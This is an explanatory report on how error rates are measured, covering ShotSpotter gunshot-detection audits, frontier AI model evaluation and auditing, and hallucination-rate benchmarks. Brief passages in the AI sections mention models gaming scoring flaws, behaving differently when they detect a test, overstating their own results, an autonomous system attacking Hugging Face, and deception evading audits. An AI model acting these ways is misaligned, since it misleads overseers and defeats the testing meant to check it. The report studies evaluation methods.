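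Edgeworth Economics also gives a "false positive rate" of 0.36% for 2022, but this is only the share of alerts that police reported as false. Nobody has measured what fraction of false alerts police report. If they reported one in ten, the true share of false alerts would be 3.6%, and if they reported one in a hundred, it would be 36%.

Campaign Zero, a group that opposes the technology, claimed that Chicago reported no false positives for six months in 2021, when the city was getting about 4,000 alerts a month. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) denies that this makes the audit unreliable, but does not say how many false alerts Chicago reported. It confirms that police normally report errors "rather than confirm ShotSpotter alerts".

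The company argues that police have a financial reason to report errors, because its contracts guarantee 90% accuracy and a force pays less if the system falls short. That incentive is weak, because a force with 4,000 alerts a month would have to document roughly 400 errors before it saved any money. An officer who finds nothing at the scene also has little reason to report it to the company.

Edgeworth Economics tested whether uneven reporting could distort the result. It removed the police forces that reported the fewest errors, and the accuracy fell by less than 1%. It then assumed that those forces had reported as often as the force at the 10th percentile and that every extra report was a real error, which also changed the accuracy by less than 1%. These tests would reveal a problem if a few forces reported much less than the rest, but not if nearly all forces reported only one error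 in ten, because the firm compared the forces only with one another. Examining the forces that reported the most errors would have been more informative, although those forces might also have had worse coverage.

The auditors disclosed that they relied on customer reports, and nothing suggests that they got the arithmetic wrong. They compared SoundThinking's claim with the company's own records, which is a useful check on its bookkeeping. But they did not check whether any alert had come from a gun, so calling the result an independent audit of accuracy is misleading.

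### What officers found at the scene

Chicago's Office of Inspector General, a city watchdog, instead counted the alerts that led to evidence of a crime. Its report, *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), covers 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded a likely gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%.

That count includes 8,346 alerts for which the city's records gave no outcome. Leaving these out raises the share to 10.9%. The count also includes about 8,400 alerts that the city had tagged as duplicates. Leaving out both groups would raise the share to about 14% at most, and only if the groups didn't overlap and none of their alerts had led to a gun crime report. The count can also overstate the system's accuracy, because officers who respond to a false alert may happen to find someone with an illegal gun.

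In June 2024, New York City's Comptroller, the city's chief auditor, published a more detailed breakdown in its *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, which shows what officers concluded about the 940 alerts they received in June 2023.

| Officers' conclusion | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
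| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

If officers were right about the confirmed and unfounded alerts, the share of alerts that were wrong was between 5% (if every unconfirmed alert was a real shot) and 87% (if none was). Officers may not always have been right, since a 911 call could confirm a shooting and callers can mistake fireworks for gunfire too. In the other months that the auditors sampled, officers confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts.

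Critics often quote only the upper figure. A University of Michigan brief (2026) uses a finding that 89% of Chicago alerts turned up no gun crime as evidence of "false positive" reports. The brief makes the opposite mistake to the company's, counting an alert as wrong because nobody has shown it to be right.

Even the lower figure of 5% is about 14 times the 0.36% that customers reported nationally. One month in one city isn't a national average, and people may set off more fireworks in June than at other times. But New York's police also had no financial reason to report false alerts, because their contract ignored them. It scored the system with this formula:

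alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed)

A false alert adds one to both the top and bottom of the fraction, so it raises the score. In February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed 30 shootings, for a score of 78%, short of the contract's 90% target. If it had sent another 165 alerts, all false, it would have scored 270 / 300, or 90%.

The formula also counts missed shootings only if the police confirmed them, but it counts every alert, confirmed or not. In 2022, the company sent 1,518 alerts in Manhattan and missed 213 shootings, for a score of 88%. If 20% of those alerts were confirmed shootings, the highest share the auditors found citywide, the system would have caught about 304 confirmed shootings and missed 213, a detection rate of 59%. This estimate is rough because Manhattan's share of confirmed alerts may have differed from the city's, and it covers only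 the borough with the worst scores.

### How far the company's reply goes

SoundThinking (2024) replied to the Comptroller that a lack of evidence at the scene doesn't show that nobody fired a gun. Casings stay in the gun if it's a revolver, and in the car if someone shoots from inside one. Some shooters pick up their casings because police can trace them. Many shots hit nobody, and witnesses may be absent or afraid to talk. The police department agreed and said that officers responding at night often can't get access to private security cameras.

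This is a good objection to calling unconfirmed alerts false, but it weakens the company's own 97% figure just as much. That figure depends on officers reporting false alerts, which they can't do if they often can't tell whether a shot was fired.

The disagreement is about how often officers find evidence after real gunfire. If they find it half the time, the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023 imply about 244 real ones, and 74% of the alerts were wrong. If they find it a quarter of the time, 48% were wrong. An error rate of 5% would mean that officers found evidence of only 14% of the real shootings they attended. That is possible, but it fits poorly with the company's claim that its precise locations help police find casings up to three times as often.

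The company also sent the Comptroller recordings of unconfirmed alerts and said that anyone could hear they were gunshots. They may well be gunshots, but the company chose the recordings, so they can show that some unconfirmed alerts were real but not how many. A random sample of the 771 recordings would have been much better evidence.

A related claim is that most gunfire never reaches the police through 911 calls. SoundThinking puts the unreported share at 75% to 80% in New York, and Edgeworth Economics cites a Brookings study that found 88% in Washington. The Brookings study used ShotSpotter's own data, so any false alerts would have looked like unreported gunfire. In New York, the Comptroller found no 911 call for 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, or 27%. That probably understates the unreported share of all gunfire, because a 911 call was one way an alert could be confirmed.

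If most gunfire goes unreported, the company's count of missed shots is also far too low, because police can report a miss only if they hear about the shot some other way, usually from a caller.

SoundThinking says the audit ignored what matters most, whether the system saves lives. A city could reasonably accept many false alerts to save lives, as hospitals do with sepsis. In June 2023, the system alerted New York's police to 33 confirmed shootings that no caller had reported. Officers also spent 427 hours answering 818 alerts that they judged unfounded or couldn't confirm, about 25 for each of those shootings. They reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds faster after an alert than after a 911 call about shots outdoors, though that comparison leaves out the time between the shots and the call.

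False alerts can also affect people who live nearby. Chicago's inspectors read 72 police reports of street stops that mentioned ShotSpotter. In 10 of them, officers gave the area's frequent alerts as a reason for stopping or searching someone. If many of those alerts were false, the system made those areas look more dangerous than they were.

### Tests with known gunfire

In a live-fire test, the testers know the correct answer because they fire the gun themselves. Max describes three such tests of ShotSpotter, in 1997, in 2006 and a later one by the company. None of them measured false alerts. The first two also took place before 2011, when the company's own reviewers took over the listening from local police. In the company's test, the guns were fired in open car parks and on playing fields, on a quiet autumn night, with an unusually large number of microphones nearby. A good result under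 those conditions is weak evidence of how well the system handles a shot between tall buildings with traffic passing.

The US Justice Department and an outside research centre ran a better-designed test of a rival system, SECURES, in two Virginia cities. They set off firecrackers as well as firing guns. They also warned that dispatch records and officers' reports, the kind of evidence SoundThinking relies on, could not be used to measure accuracy. On a web page titled *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system for false alerts?*, SoundThinking answers with the 0.5% figure from customer reports and mentions no test.

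A city could run a blind test by firing into bullet traps at times and places the company's reviewers don't know in advance. It would need to vary the guns, streets, weather and background noise, and mix in fireworks and construction sounds. Dispatchers would have to know about each test so they could hold officers back. The results would give a detection rate and a false positive rate for each kind of noise.

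The share of real alerts that are wrong also depends on how common each noise is in the neighbourhood, so the city needs its own recordings to measure it. It could put separate microphones in a few areas and ask independent experts to classify the sounds without knowing which ones had triggered an alert. The same recordings would reveal shots that the system missed and nobody reported. The experts would make mistakes too, so the city should include some of its known gunshots and firecrackers to measure how often they do. Continuous recording could pick up conversations, so the city would need strict limits on what it kept.

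A cheaper first step would be to investigate a random sample of alerts much more thoroughly, with officers returning in daylight to search again, knock on doors and collect video. If they could determine whether each of 300 alerts was correct and found that 30% were wrong, the true share would probably be between 25% and 35%, a far more useful range than New York's 5% to 87%.

Chicago dropped ShotSpotter in 2024 and plans to try a new system in six police districts (WTTW News, *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System*, 2026). In November 2026, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026). Before signing, the city could require the vendor to hand over its recordings and accept unannounced tests, with payments that depend on both false alerts and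 missed shots.

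## Language models: company tests and outside evaluators

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write software, summarise a contract or suggest what a rash might be. No single test covers all of these uses, and errors are harder to define than for a gunshot detector, which has only one job. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, choose what to test before each release, run most of the tests themselves and decide which results to publish.

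### How a company tests a model

Most of this testing concerns serious dangers. Staff give the model questions and tasks to find out whether it can, for example, write code for a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. They also try to get past its safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. The company compares the results with limits in its own safety policy and decides whether to release the model. It then publishes a system card, which describes the model's behaviour and risks and how the company tested them.

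OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, distinguishes three kinds of claims that a test can support: whether a model is capable of something, how well its safeguards withstand a particular attack, and how it compares with other models under the same conditions. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to state the claim and give evidence that the result is valid. A high score is not always valid, because a model can sometimes earn one by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

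According to OpenAI, some outsiders run their own tests in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, some review the company's methods, and specialists try the model on tasks from their own fields. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, also describes outside assessors who supply skills or staff that a developer lacks. These assessors are useful, but they add to the developer's own testing rather than check it.

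Government institutes also test some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

### The case for company testing and the case against

A company can test its model in ways that almost no outsider can. It can examine the model's internal workings, compare versions from different stages of training, and switch off the safeguards to see what would happen if they failed. Its engineers know how they built the model and can start fixing a fault the day they find it.

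Security is another good reason to keep testing inside the company. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without the company's safeguards, so every outsider with deep access adds some risk. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two leading companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Publishing a detailed account of how a model could help someone build a biological weapon might also help someone build one.

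But a company that chooses its own tests can miss a danger that nobody there has thought of, even if it runs every test carefully. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a release date. Both problems can occur even when the staff are honest.

Testing can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument, since it tests models for a living and wants deeper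 access to them, but the attack is a strong example.

Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness as a further problem. A model may detect that it is being tested and respond differently, as some examiners in Houston may have done. Its test results would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

The company also controls what the public learns. A reader of a system card usually can't tell whether the company softened a bad result or left it out. When the Justice Department left unfavourable results out of its defence of hair comparison, critics could catch the omission because the FBI had published the full study. If a company never publishes a test, outsiders have nothing to check the system card against.

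### What each level of audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* surveyed outside testing as it stood in December 2025 and found that its scope, depth and reporting varied widely. Most outside evaluators tested the models and paid much less attention to companies' safeguards or how companies made safety decisions. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, and many omitted details of the methods. Companies often updated their systems without giving evaluators a chance to repeat the tests.

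The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an audit can establish. The costs in the table are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Duration | What the audit can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Inputs and outputs of several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Weeks to a few months | Differences between documents and practice, deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
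| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff in several departments | Months | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | The inner workings of all models, training data, internal messages about safety | Several years | Deception that also defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
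| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

The level describes how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

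An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But the auditor may have lacked the time or skill to draw out an ability that a determined attacker would find. The rule of three can't give an upper limit here, because an attacker looks for the one method that works, and the test items may not include it.

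The tests may also be too easy. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that many frontier models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that evaluators struggle to measure what the models can do. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, has written that the science is too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe.

An accurate audit of one model can also mislead readers about the company. The company may run other versions with fewer safeguards, for its own staff or for particular customers. It may change a filter or connect the model to a new tool after the audit ends, much as New York's laboratory changed its DNA software after a state commission had approved it. At AAL-2, auditors would check that the model they tested is the one customers are using.

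*Frontier AI Auditing* counts a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so they had a stake in how the paper classified that review. In another early example, outsiders reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. Such reviews can expose a weak argument or a badly designed test, but the reviewers start from evidence the company chose to gather.

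OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems. A rival has the skill and the motive to find faults, as the competing developers of DNA software did. But it isn't a third party, because it has a stake in the result. A company that publishes harsh findings about a competitor can also expect the same in return. The two companies may overlook the same dangers because they build similar products in similar ways.

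### Who pays and who chooses the questions

An evaluator can be independent of the company in one respect and depend on it in another. An outside laboratory might fund its own work but need the company's permission to run a test, while a contractor the company pays might be completely free to publish.

*Frontier AI Auditing* cites the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals to show what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their income. Companies that sell proficiency tests to crime laboratories face similar pressure to please their customers. From AAL-3 upwards, the paper would require someone other than the company under audit to fund the audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. It says that safety claims rest entirely on the companies'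 own tests or on assessors the companies select. That overlooks the government institutes, but companies do have a great deal of choice over who assesses them.

Donations can create conflicts too. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard lets the evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating a job with the company whose model it is testing.

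*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. A donor with shares in an AI company might hope for a reassuring result, while a donor worried about catastrophe might expect an alarming one. Both ties are reasons for evaluators to disclose their funding and for readers to give more weight to results that somebody else has reproduced, though neither shows that any particular evaluation was wrong.

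Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing tasks or translations and setting the framework, which includes deciding what counts as harm and how to score an answer. An outsider who writes a hundred questions still has limited influence if the company decides which answers count as failures.

Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing, funding and model access it relied on never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Still, an evaluator that can't repeat its test after a model is updated can't know whether its result still holds. In their scheme, a grant gives an evaluator control of its resources for the funded period,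 while free computing credits give only partial control because the provider can withdraw them. Bak-Coleman's criticism suggests that a grant can also create a conflict of interest if the donor owns shares in the company being tested.

Even an outsider who writes the whole test usually has to reveal it to the company. To test a private model, evaluators send their questions to the company's computers, and the company could use those questions to prepare its next model. NIST avoids this problem in face recognition because developers send it their programs, but an AI company is unlikely to hand over the weights of its best model.

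In a 2026 pilot, AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI audits, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google hid agreed parts of its code, and the hardware produced evidence of which software was running, so AVERI didn't need to see the model's weights. AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the arrangement. The pilot was an advance on earlier trials of similar technology with Anthropic and the British institute, which had used only small systems that no customer relied on.

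### Who controls access and who may publish

AI companies choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models. One person interviewed by Axios said that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side", and blamed this for short testing periods and limited access. Bak-Coleman makes a related criticism of AEF-1, which can't stop an evaluator from worrying that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. That worry can affect what the evaluator writes even if no one makes a threat.

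In September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, whose staff would become "embedded assessors". These assessors may see some internal models and training processes and speak to some employees.

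NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

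OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why the pilot differs from what was promised. The limits on assessors' conversations with employees matter because employees know which tests the company ran but left out of its system card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but shares the view that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's programme will create meaningful oversight.

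The assessors may publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information. Some removal is necessary because a report could expose a trade secret or a security weakness. But OpenAI decides what is confidential, and readers can't tell whether a missing passage was removed for that reason or because it was embarrassing. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors publish a shorter version and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Someone outside the company could then compare the two.

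The public has to take embedded assessors' word for what they see in private, a compromise that NIST refused in its review of DNA software. This is probably the right choice for the assessors, because much of what they examine can't safely be made public, but it leaves readers heavily dependent on their independence. Outsiders with special access can still publish uncomfortable findings. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, and NPR found that some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation.

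### Who can be sued

A company can close the accounts of researchers who test its model without an invitation, or threaten to sue them, as Adan and colleagues note. This has led to calls for a safe harbour, a rule protecting people who look for faults in good faith. The rule would matter most to researchers without a contract, who depend least on the company's approval and have the least protection.

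Auditors should not be immune from every lawsuit, however, because one who leaks a company's secrets or carelessly approves a dangerous system can harm people. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends protection only for auditors who follow established good practice, and a supervisory body that could withdraw their accreditation. A researcher who reports a fault and an auditor who vouches for a system create different risks, so the law could reasonably give the researcher more protection.

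*Frontier AI Auditing* says that audits could also help developers in court and help businesses that use their models show that they took reasonable care. This gives companies a reason to accept audits, but a shallow audit is more harmful than none if a company can use it to defeat a claim by someone its system injured. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people, miss the most important causes of risk, or neglect the harms that affect people most. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do.

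### When an AI system reports on its own work

AI models now run experiments and write up the results, so a model can report on its own performance. For example, a company might ask a model to devise a better training method, and the model might report success even though its method achieved only a tenth of the improvement that human researchers did.

Anyone who read only the write-up would overrate the method, and measuring the improvement separately would expose the error. A company that relies on models to run its safety tests needs the same kind of check. A separate program should calculate the scores, and a person should be able to inspect the raw records.

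Outside auditors may face this problem too. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends automating audits where possible and suggests that AI could summarise documents too sensitive for the auditor to read. If the company's own model wrote those summaries, the auditor would rely on the system under audit for evidence about it. At AAL-2, auditors would rerun a sample of the company's tests to confirm that it ran them as described. They could also ask to read a random sample of the originals under tight security and compare them with the summaries.

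### Dangerous abilities and everyday errors

A test for a dangerous ability measures whether a model has that ability, not how often it gives bad legal or medical advice. Suppose a model writes working attack code in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of succeeding at least once. An evaluator should therefore report that the model has the ability, even though 95% of its attempts fail.

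A model that answers 95% of legal questions correctly has some legal ability, but a law firm that asks it 1,000 questions a month will receive about 50 wrong answers. The firm needs to know how often the product it bought gets an ordinary question wrong on the first answer. An evaluator testing for dangerous abilities may switch off the safeguards, try many times and keep the best result. Both kinds of test are useful, but a model that passes every test for dangerous abilities can still invent court cases.

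OpenAI describes three kinds of claim, none of which is an error rate for a particular use. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers harm from unreliable answers, such as false medical information. But when it compared its list of risks with 300 recent AI incidents, it excluded a machine learning book with invented citations because the harm was too small. That makes sense for audits meant to prevent large-scale harm, but lawyers need to worry about invented citations. The paper also leaves out companies that only use other companies' models, and says that high-risk settings need their own assessments.

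None of these arrangements makes anyone responsible for those assessments. OpenAI's specialists come closest because they try the model on tasks from their own fields, but they advise the company on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Developers and researchers also publish error rates on fixed sets of questions, which may differ from the questions a particular firm or hospital asks.

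The deployer is best placed to measure the model's error rate in its own work. A law firm, for example, could pick 300 real questions at random and have experienced lawyers answer them without seeing the model's answers. If 15 of the model's answers were wrong, the measured error rate would be 5%, and the true rate on such questions could plausibly be from about 3% to 8%. The firm would have to repeat the test when the developer updated the model. It should also keep a separate count of the mistakes its staff caught, because a wrong answer that a lawyer corrects does less harm than one that reaches a judge.

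When someone at home asks a chatbot about chest pain, there is no hospital or law firm to run such a test. The company that built the model also deploys it. It has a record of the conversation but usually doesn't learn the diagnosis, and the doctor who makes the diagnosis may not find out what the chatbot advised.

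## Language models: what the published error rates count

Anyone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answers can look up how models did on fixed sets of questions with known answers. In autumn 2026, leading models had "hallucination rates" from 4% to 59% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A model's hallucination rate on this test is not the chance that an answer is wrong.

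### Three error rates from one set of answers

The test has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Models answer without tools such as web search. Another language model compares each response with the stored answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The last category covers abstentions, when a model declines to answer or says it doesn't know, much as a firearms examiner might report an inconclusive result.

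Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 incorrectly, and says it doesn't know the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%, although it answered only 20% of all the questions incorrectly.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
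|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Questions the model answered | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 20 / 40 | 50% |

Someone reading an answer needs the 25%, because it is the chance that an answer from this model is wrong, just as the share of wrong alerts is the chance that an alert is wrong. A firm that sends the model 1,000 similar questions a month needs the 20%, because it can use that rate to estimate that it will get about 200 wrong answers. The 50% measures how well the model avoids answering questions it would get wrong, and is most useful to a developer trying to reduce guessing and to people whose questions are mostly too hard for the model.

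In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Both ran at "max" effort, where effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave the October figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two Google models. The Google models ran at "high", which is the top setting for Argon according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

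The company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Readers can work out the other rates from it. The last column below excludes partial answers.

| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 21% |
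| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58% | about 5% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48% | about 2% | about 4% |

For every 100 questions, Opus gave about 17 more right answers than Argon and about 15 more wrong ones. A user who can easily check an answer may prefer Opus, and one who can't should probably prefer Argon. Neither should expect these exact rates in ordinary use, because many chatbots can search the web and the test questions are deliberately hard. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models.

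A model's hallucination rate can rise even as the model improves. If the model in the invented example learned the answers to ten questions on which it used to abstain, it would still give 20 wrong answers, but the number of questions it failed to answer correctly would fall from 40 to 30, so its rate would rise from 50% to 67%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50% in October, and its successor's was 59% in November. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 66%, for example, could produce that increase without any more wrong answers.

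The rate also doesn't count lucky guesses. Suppose the model in the example knew only 50 answers, guessed on 30 other questions and got 10 of them right. The totals would be the same, but it would have guessed on 60% of the questions it didn't know, not 50%.

The hallucination rates OpenAI publishes are far lower. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% within about three hours, according to archived copies of the page compared by Fortune (2026). The published rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol also changed, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform.

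OpenAI's 2% and Artificial Analysis's 50% for the same model could both be right. A model that answers 96% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to half of the rest is wrong on 2% of all questions and on 50% of those it didn't answer correctly. To tell whether this explains the gap, a reader would need to know which questions OpenAI used and what total it divided the number of wrong answers by.

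### Scoring that rewards a guess

Many tests of language models report only accuracy, so an abstention scores no better than a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explain why this rewards guessing. If a test asks for a stranger's birthday, a model that names a day has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that abstains has none. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains. Developers who pick the most accurate version will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

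OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and almost never abstained. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it was wrong nearly three times as often. Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern with its own test, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% of the questions right. Their hallucination rates, the share of the remaining questions that they answered wrongly, were 64% and 81%, so GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers for every 100 questions.

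Accuracy still depends mostly on knowledge, because blind guesses at open questions rarely succeed. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered about twice as many questions as the newer model but scored only two points higher. The website Live in the Future therefore goes too far when it summarises a later paper by Kalai's team as showing that the highest-scoring models are those most willing to bluff, not those that know the most. However, accuracy scores don't penalise a developer for the wrong answers that come with a gain like o4-mini's two points.

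Penalty scoring deducts points for wrong answers. Under the net score, a model gains one point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) points on average, so answering beats abstaining only when p is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses k points, the threshold is k / (k + 1), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

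The size of the penalty can reverse a ranking. These scores, per 100 questions, come from the autumn results.

| Points lost for each wrong answer | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 9 | about −90 | about 17 | about 29 |

Opus comes first with no penalty and last with a penalty of 9. The bottom row is calculated as if the models would have given the same answers whatever the penalty, but a model told that it loses nine points for a mistake might abstain more. Kalai and colleagues therefore want test instructions to include the penalty. Testers could then also see whether a model can adjust its caution to the situation. A hospital, for example, would want a different level of caution from a quiz team.

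No single penalty suits every use. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a model should never make up facts, but that a failed attempt can still be useful in other work, such as writing new code. A programmer can run the code and see that it fails, while someone reading an invented court case may have no reason to doubt it.

Artificial Analysis also ranks models by an overall index, which gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. This weighting still discourages blind guessing. If a model gets 60% of the questions right and abstains on the rest, one more guess raises its expected index score only if the guess has a better than 56% chance of being right.

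### How much a score can vary by chance

A test uses a sample of the questions that people could ask, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If a model gets a proportion p of n independent questions right, the interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that scores 80% on a test of 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 88%. If researchers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true rate. Two models that score 80% and 84% on such a test may well be equally good.

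AA-Omniscience has enough questions to distinguish Google's two models. Carbon failed to answer about 1,260 questions correctly, so the interval around its hallucination rate of 11% runs from about 9% to 13%. Argon's runs from about 3% to 5%. Chance alone could explain the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol's 55%. If each model failed on about 1,000 questions, the margin of error on that difference would be slightly more than four points.

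These intervals are too narrow if the questions aren't independent. Suppose a reading test asks ten questions about each of ten documents. A model that misunderstands one document may get all ten of its questions wrong, so the hundred questions could provide little more information than ten independent ones. The same problem affected the firearms studies in which many comparisons shared a pistol. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the margin of error on popular tests.

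Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. Averaging several runs reduces that variation, but not the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 100 tasks in GDP.pdf, a test of working with long documents, five times. If a model always succeeded on half of the tasks and always failed on the rest, treating its 500 attempts as independent would give a margin of error of about 4 points. The correct margin, based on 100 tasks, is about 10 points.

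The company reports a confidence interval of less than ±1% for its overall index, based on more than ten runs of some models. A commenter on the forum Hacker News quoted this figure in *This is really a great achievement* and complained that the company had not shown the data behind it. Even with the data, an interval based on repeated runs would show only how much the index might change if the company ran the same questions again, not how much it depends on which questions the company chose.

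An average can also hide inconsistency. On AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis test, Artificial Analysis counts a task as passed only if all five attempts succeed. A model with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would average 80% but pass only 33% of the tasks (0.8^5). Someone asking a single question should look at the average, but a company that wants the same report every week should look at the stricter figure.

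### When the answer key is wrong

The formula for sampling error assumes that the answer key is right. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake will appear to have an error rate of 3%. Mistakes in the key hardly matter for a weak model, but they can account for most of a strong model's apparent errors. With the same key, a model with a true error rate of 1% would appear to be wrong about 4% of the time, and three-quarters of those apparent errors would come from mistakes in the key.

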